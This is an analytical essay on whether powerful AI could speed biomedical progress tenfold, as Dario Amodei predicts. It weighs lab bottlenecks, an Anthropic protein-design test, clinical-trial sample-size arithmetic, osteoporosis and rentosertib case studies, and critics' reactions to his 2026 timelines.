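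McCarty made much the same case in his 2024 reply to Amodei. He noted that copying DNA into cells can take a week and that a human cell takes a day to divide. He also pointed to the price of making DNA, which fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10 but has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein of 1,000 building blocks needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300 before any testing. At that price, the DNA for 100,000 such proteins would cost about $30 million.

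He also complains about the data, because most methods capture a cell at one moment and do not show how it changes. Even direct experiments can give confusing results. When scientists deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest seemed normal. McCarty attributes this to other proteins, which can often fill in for a missing one. Deleting ART to find its function could give similarly confusing results.

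Robots could take over some of this work, but Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, is sceptical about how much. He points to the leaking rubber gasket that set his laboratory back six months. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not have been there, and nobody would have known to program it to look. He expects humans to stay closely involved until robots can notice such things on their own.

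Amodei has three answers to all this: run many experiments at once, choose them better, and invent faster methods.

ART is relevant to the first. The agents produced 19 reports in under a day, and if each needs two years of laboratory work, a big enough laboratory could follow up all 19 at once. Each answer would still take two years, but the laboratory would get many more answers in that time, and Amodei's tenfold claim is about the number of discoveries. That number would then be limited by laboratory space and staff, at least while humans do all the bench work, and by how many of the 19 leads are good.

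### Designing proteins that bind

A test described in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) gives better evidence for the other two answers. Two Claude models had to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. They ran publicly available design programs, chose where on each target to attach, and ranked the results. They had 48 hours for all the targets together in one set-up, and 24 hours for each target in another. The same job takes a specialist weeks or months per target.

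Two outside companies then made the proteins and tested them. One of them, Adaptyv, did not know which model had made each design. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) stuck to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. The exception was a bacterial protein whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to, and none of the 90 designs for it worked.

The usual success rate is 10 to 15%. At the midpoint, 12.5%, a laboratory must test eight designs for each one that works, compared with fewer than four at 27%. Choosing better experiments therefore roughly halved the laboratory work per success. The comparison is loose because some targets are much harder than others. On a target called RBX1, for which Adaptyv had held a public competition, the best set-up had a success rate of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants.

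Faster design speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor than it speeds up the design step. If a specialist needs four weeks to design the proteins and a laboratory needs three weeks to test them, the project takes 49 days. With two days of design, it takes 23 days, which is about twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require faster testing.

Adaptyv has made some progress towards that with a method that doesn't use living cells. It extracts the machinery that cells use to make proteins and runs it in a tube, with robots doing the pipetting. This cuts part of McCarty's week, because nobody has to wait for bacteria to grow. Rodriques's worry also matters less, because the robots repeat one standard procedure thousands of times instead of having to handle a new one.

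In exchange for speed, the test measures only whether a protein sticks to its target and how tightly. It uses no cells, so it can't show whether sticking does anything useful. Adaptyv, which sells these tests and so has reason to be enthusiastic, says a drug would still need a stable form that companies can manufacture, the intended effect in living cells, tests in more realistic tissue models, and evidence of safety and benefit in animals and people. It expects each step to be harder than the last. Claude also designed everything in a single round, without seeing any results, so the test did not show whether Claude can learn from its failures.

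Routine chemical analysis also involves more waiting than thinking. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a laboratory's check on a compound, and Claude returned results matching the laboratory's in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but a chemist usually spends only half an hour to an hour on the analysis itself. The chemists had run a second measurement on the third day to confirm what some of the signals were. Claude proposed the same check and also needed the new data before it could finish.

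None of these tests involved animals. Mithril Medicine went from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months, which covers much more of the work than a binding test does. But the total alone does not show whether Mithril saved time in choosing the idea, making the treatment or testing it. Mice also respond to a treatment much sooner than most human diseases run their course, and years of testing in people would still follow.

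## Vaccines and drugs in human trials

A treatment that works in mice still has to pass three phases of human trials, which take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. At that pace, ten years of powerful AI would leave time for only one attempt at each disease. Amodei's forecast allows for "a few tries", so it depends on trials becoming much faster.

In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment. Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome researchers use to judge whether the drug works. Some endpoints matter to patients directly, such as death or a broken bone. Others are surrogates,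 such as bone density, which researchers can measure sooner and which they expect to predict the outcome patients care about.

### Why Amodei expects faster trials

Amodei blames bureaucracy for part of the delay, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well gets approved much faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. He allows roughly a year from start to finish for future drugs.

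The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then asked him to suppose that they took a year. Some critics have since quoted Patel's line as Amodei's, but the mistake matters little because Amodei had given the same figure in 2024.

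### What made the COVID-19 vaccines fast

Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, began Phase 3 on 27 July and received emergency authorisation in the United States on 18 December. Amodei mentions this nine-month period, although full approval took until January 2022.

In *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine*, Baden and colleagues (2021) reported on a trial of about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. In the placebo group, 185 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, a reduction of 94%.

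Moderna also had advantages that few drug developers have. The virus was spreading so fast that nearly 200 volunteers fell ill within four months. The US government put billions of dollars into vaccines and bought doses before anyone knew whether they worked, so companies could build factories and start large trials without risking bankruptcy. Moderna began Phase 3 while it was still following volunteers from the earlier phases, which a company spending its own money would hesitate to do. It started with technology other scientists had spent decades developing.

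Two months would have been very hard to achieve, because the two doses were four weeks apart and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted about two months of safety data after the second, or about three months in total. Researchers could have measured the benefit sooner with a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. According to Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, nobody ran one before the first vaccines were in use, partly because of ethical debates and partly because the science was not ready.

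### What a large effect buys

Amodei gives no numbers for how much a larger effect would shorten a trial, but a standard formula gives a rough answer. It estimates how many events, such as deaths or fractures, researchers must observe before they can tell a real effect from chance:

events ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the treated group's event rate divided by the control group's. A ratio of 0.8 means the drug prevents a fifth of the events. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 applies when the two groups are the same size.

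For a ratio of 0.8, the formula gives about 630 events. If, say, 2% of the control group break a bone each year, the treated group's rate is 1.6% and the average is 1.8%. Observing 630 fractures therefore takes about 35,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year).

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Person-years, if 2% of the control group have an event each year |
|---|---|---|
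| 0.8 | 630 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 4,400 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 1,700 |

A three-year trial therefore needs fewer than 600 patients for a drug that prevents 70% of fractures, but nearly 12,000 for one that prevents 20%. Amodei is right that weak drugs are a large part of why trials are so big.

The formula covers only whether the drug works. Doctors must also find and enrol the patients. A treatment for a chronic disease has to keep working, which nobody can check in a few months. Small trials are also bad at detecting harm. If 280 people take a drug for three years and none has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be about 1%. That would be far too high for a serious side effect in a drug that millions of healthy older people might take. Some harms appear only after years of use, however many patients join the trial.

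### Osteoporosis, where good drugs did not bring fast trials

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes as long however confident the researchers are, and a better drug doesn't make a disease that develops over decades develop any faster.

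Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes very similar bone loss, and drugs that help these rats usually help people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates are in late-stage development. Teslo blames the use of fractures as the trial endpoint. Fractures are fairly rare, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

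These figures fit the calculation above, in which a hazard ratio of 0.8 required nearly 12,000 people for three years. Raising the success rate from 83.7% to 100% would cut the cost per successful trial by only about 16%, while a much larger effect could in principle cut it by more than 90%. Teslo's distinction between success and speed therefore leaves out the size of the effect, which influences both. She mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider this a general solution.

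The history of osteoporosis drugs supports her more than the formula does. In *Denosumab for Prevention of Fractures in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, Cummings and colleagues (2009) reported that the drug prevented 68% of new spine fractures but only 20% of fractures elsewhere. These effects are close to the ratios of 0.3 and 0.8 in the table. A trial of a few hundred women could have detected the first effect, but the researchers followed about 7,900 for three years because they also needed to know about safety and about hip fractures, which are rarer and more dangerous. For a small trial to be enough, an AI-designed drug would need a large effect on every outcome that matters, and few harms.

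Good existing drugs also make it harder to test new ones. Doctors can't ethically give a placebo to patients at high risk when an effective treatment exists. Suppose the standard drug prevents 70% of fractures and a new one prevents 90%. A trial of the new drug would need about 540 person-years against a placebo but about 6,500 against the standard drug, twelve times as many, because both groups would have few fractures. If AI produced excellent drugs, later improvements on them would be slow to prove.

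Trial costs may not fully explain the lack of investment, because patients can already buy cheap generic drugs that work fairly well. But Teslo also cites broader evidence from a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that companies invested 112% more in blood cancers than in solid tumours. About 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If trials stay slow, companies might use AI mostly on diseases for which treatments can be tested quickly and neglect ageing, where Amodei hopes for some of the most dramatic results.

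### Could a cure be too obvious to need a long trial?

One reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press's website thought she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argued that if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up. This is a fair answer for diseases that people already have, but a weaker one for prevention, which is what Amodei predicts for Alzheimer's. People who take a preventive drug feel well at the start and, if it works, stay well, so researchers can't tell whether it works until enough people in the control group fall ill.

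Teslo also doubts that AI could design such drugs without more trials. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, and results in animals often don't carry over to people. The missing human data would come from small early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Better AI therefore needs more trials, and each round takes as long as the trial does. Martin Borch Jensen, the chief scientist of Gordian Biotechnology, similarly says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "that we can't scale".

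The same reader replied that a powerful AI would need no more data than human researchers do, and might invent accurate simulations or grow organs to test drugs on. Amodei hopes for something similar. The osteoporosis rat shows that a good stand-in for patients can greatly improve the odds of success, but biologists have found few that good. They would also need human results to know whether a new one was as reliable.

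### What each side would change

Amodei agrees with Teslo that better drugs will not fix the system by themselves. In the February interview he predicted that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that "the pipeline will get jammed up". The osteoporosis figures show how this could happen, since running ten Phase 3 trials of that size at once would need 100,000 to 160,000 volunteers.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some experiments. An AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need not test it on several animal species. It might choose doses more accurately, or build a "synthetic control arm" from existing data so that fewer patients need to join the comparison group. He also wants new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases.

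Teslo also wants more surrogate endpoints, but she expects institutions to be the main obstacle. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She argues that the science was good enough, but the data were spread across many companies, no company had much reason to pay for something its rivals could use for free, and the approval process was long and opaque. AI could analyse the data quickly once someone persuaded the companies to share it.

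Surrogates can also mislead. In a 1990 trial of fluoride for osteoporosis, Riggs and colleagues found that bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% over four years, but the new bone was weak, and the women had no fewer spine fractures and more fractures elsewhere. Doctors trust a surrogate because it predicted the right outcome for earlier drugs, but it may not do so for a drug that works in a new way. This complicates Amodei's argument, because he expects AI to invent entirely new kinds of treatment. When a reader raised similar worries, Teslo replied that she would accept some less effective drugs in exchange for more drugs overall.

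Teslo recommends Australia's notification system for early trials. An ethics committee there reviews the science and safety of most early trials. The researchers then notify the regulator, which can inspect or halt a trial but doesn't repeat the review. In the United States, researchers generally need to satisfy both an ethics board and the FDA. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trials start about twice as fast. Faster starts would help produce the human data that AI needs, but would do little to shorten a five-year fracture trial.

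### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| February 2021 | It chooses a molecule to develop |
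| November 2021 | The first volunteer, in Australia, takes a very small dose |
| 2023 | Phase 2 begins in China |
| November 2024 | Insilico announces the first Phase 2 results |
| 9 September 2026 | The first patient in Phase 3 takes the drug |
| 2029 or 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes the Phase 2 trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial's main endpoint was safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The result is promising, but the groups were so small that the average change could plausibly have been anywhere from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres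 on the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on placebo. These ranges overlap a great deal, so a larger trial is needed to establish whether the drug works.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule. When the company announced the first Phase 3 dose in September 2026, it reported that its lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years. Human testing would then have lasted about eight or nine years, slightly longer than the average. Even if AI had cut the work of getting from the target to a molecule to a day, approval would probably still come no earlier than 2028.

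Rentosertib is not a test of Amodei's main claim, because Insilico's AI was far from "powerful" in his sense and the drug may not have the kind of dramatic effect he expects. But biology does not explain all of the delay. Nearly two years passed between the first Phase 2 results and the first Phase 3 dose. If planning, fundraising and negotiations with regulators took up most of that time, a capable AI could have helped. So could a government willing to pay in advance, as governments did for the COVID-19 vaccines.

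AI can also increase the number of drugs in trials at once. Insilico has developed at least 28 drugs with generative AI, and nearly half are in clinical trials, according to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*. This fits Amodei's argument about working on many projects in parallel, although each drug still has to go through the same trial phases.

A personalised cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck is further along. 张 reported that it met its main endpoint in a Phase 3 melanoma trial in August 2026. Its makers use machine learning in its design, but Transformer says it is a huge stretch to claim that AI discovered the vaccine, whose human trials began before ChatGPT existed.

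### "Less than ten years"

In August 2026, Amodei wrote that promising an AI cure for cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. He also accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not delivered on their promises, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Five weeks later, he again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*.

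Amodei went further in a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, before it sold shares to the public. He predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than ten years, according to 박 (2026), in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*.

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, was among those who called the timeline impossible, Constantin reported. *MIT Technology Review* agreed in *Here's how AI is hijacking the drug industry from the inside*. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine argued that drugs typically spend seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. It added that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had raised $5 billion but had not begun any human trials.

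Drug executives expect smaller gains. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told the magazine that AI was "creeping into everything" the company does, and that Pfizer hoped to double the number of promising drugs it could successfully test in late-stage trials. The head of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. That would be 1.5 times as fast, while Amodei's essay describes a roughly tenfold speed-up. Executives know the trial system well, but they may not be assuming AI as capable as Amodei's "country of geniuses" when they make these forecasts.

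Amodei's wording has also changed. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that in 2024 he counted his timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for the four diseases. For heart disease, he predicted much better treatment, not that it would become a relic. He also called the whole essay guesswork, a very different tone from a sales pitch to investors.

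"Less than ten years" from November 2026 means before November 2036. If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028 and human trials still take 7.5 years, a drug that entered Phase 1 on the first day would be approved in mid-2035. That leaves about 16 months to design the drug, test it in animals and manufacture it, with no time to try again if it fails. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for a single lucky drug, but reasonable for ending four groups of diseases by then, unless trials become much faster.

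Approval alone would not eliminate a disease. In the February interview, Amodei distinguished between when a cure exists and when everyone has it. He noted that COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach people, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some fifty years after the vaccine.
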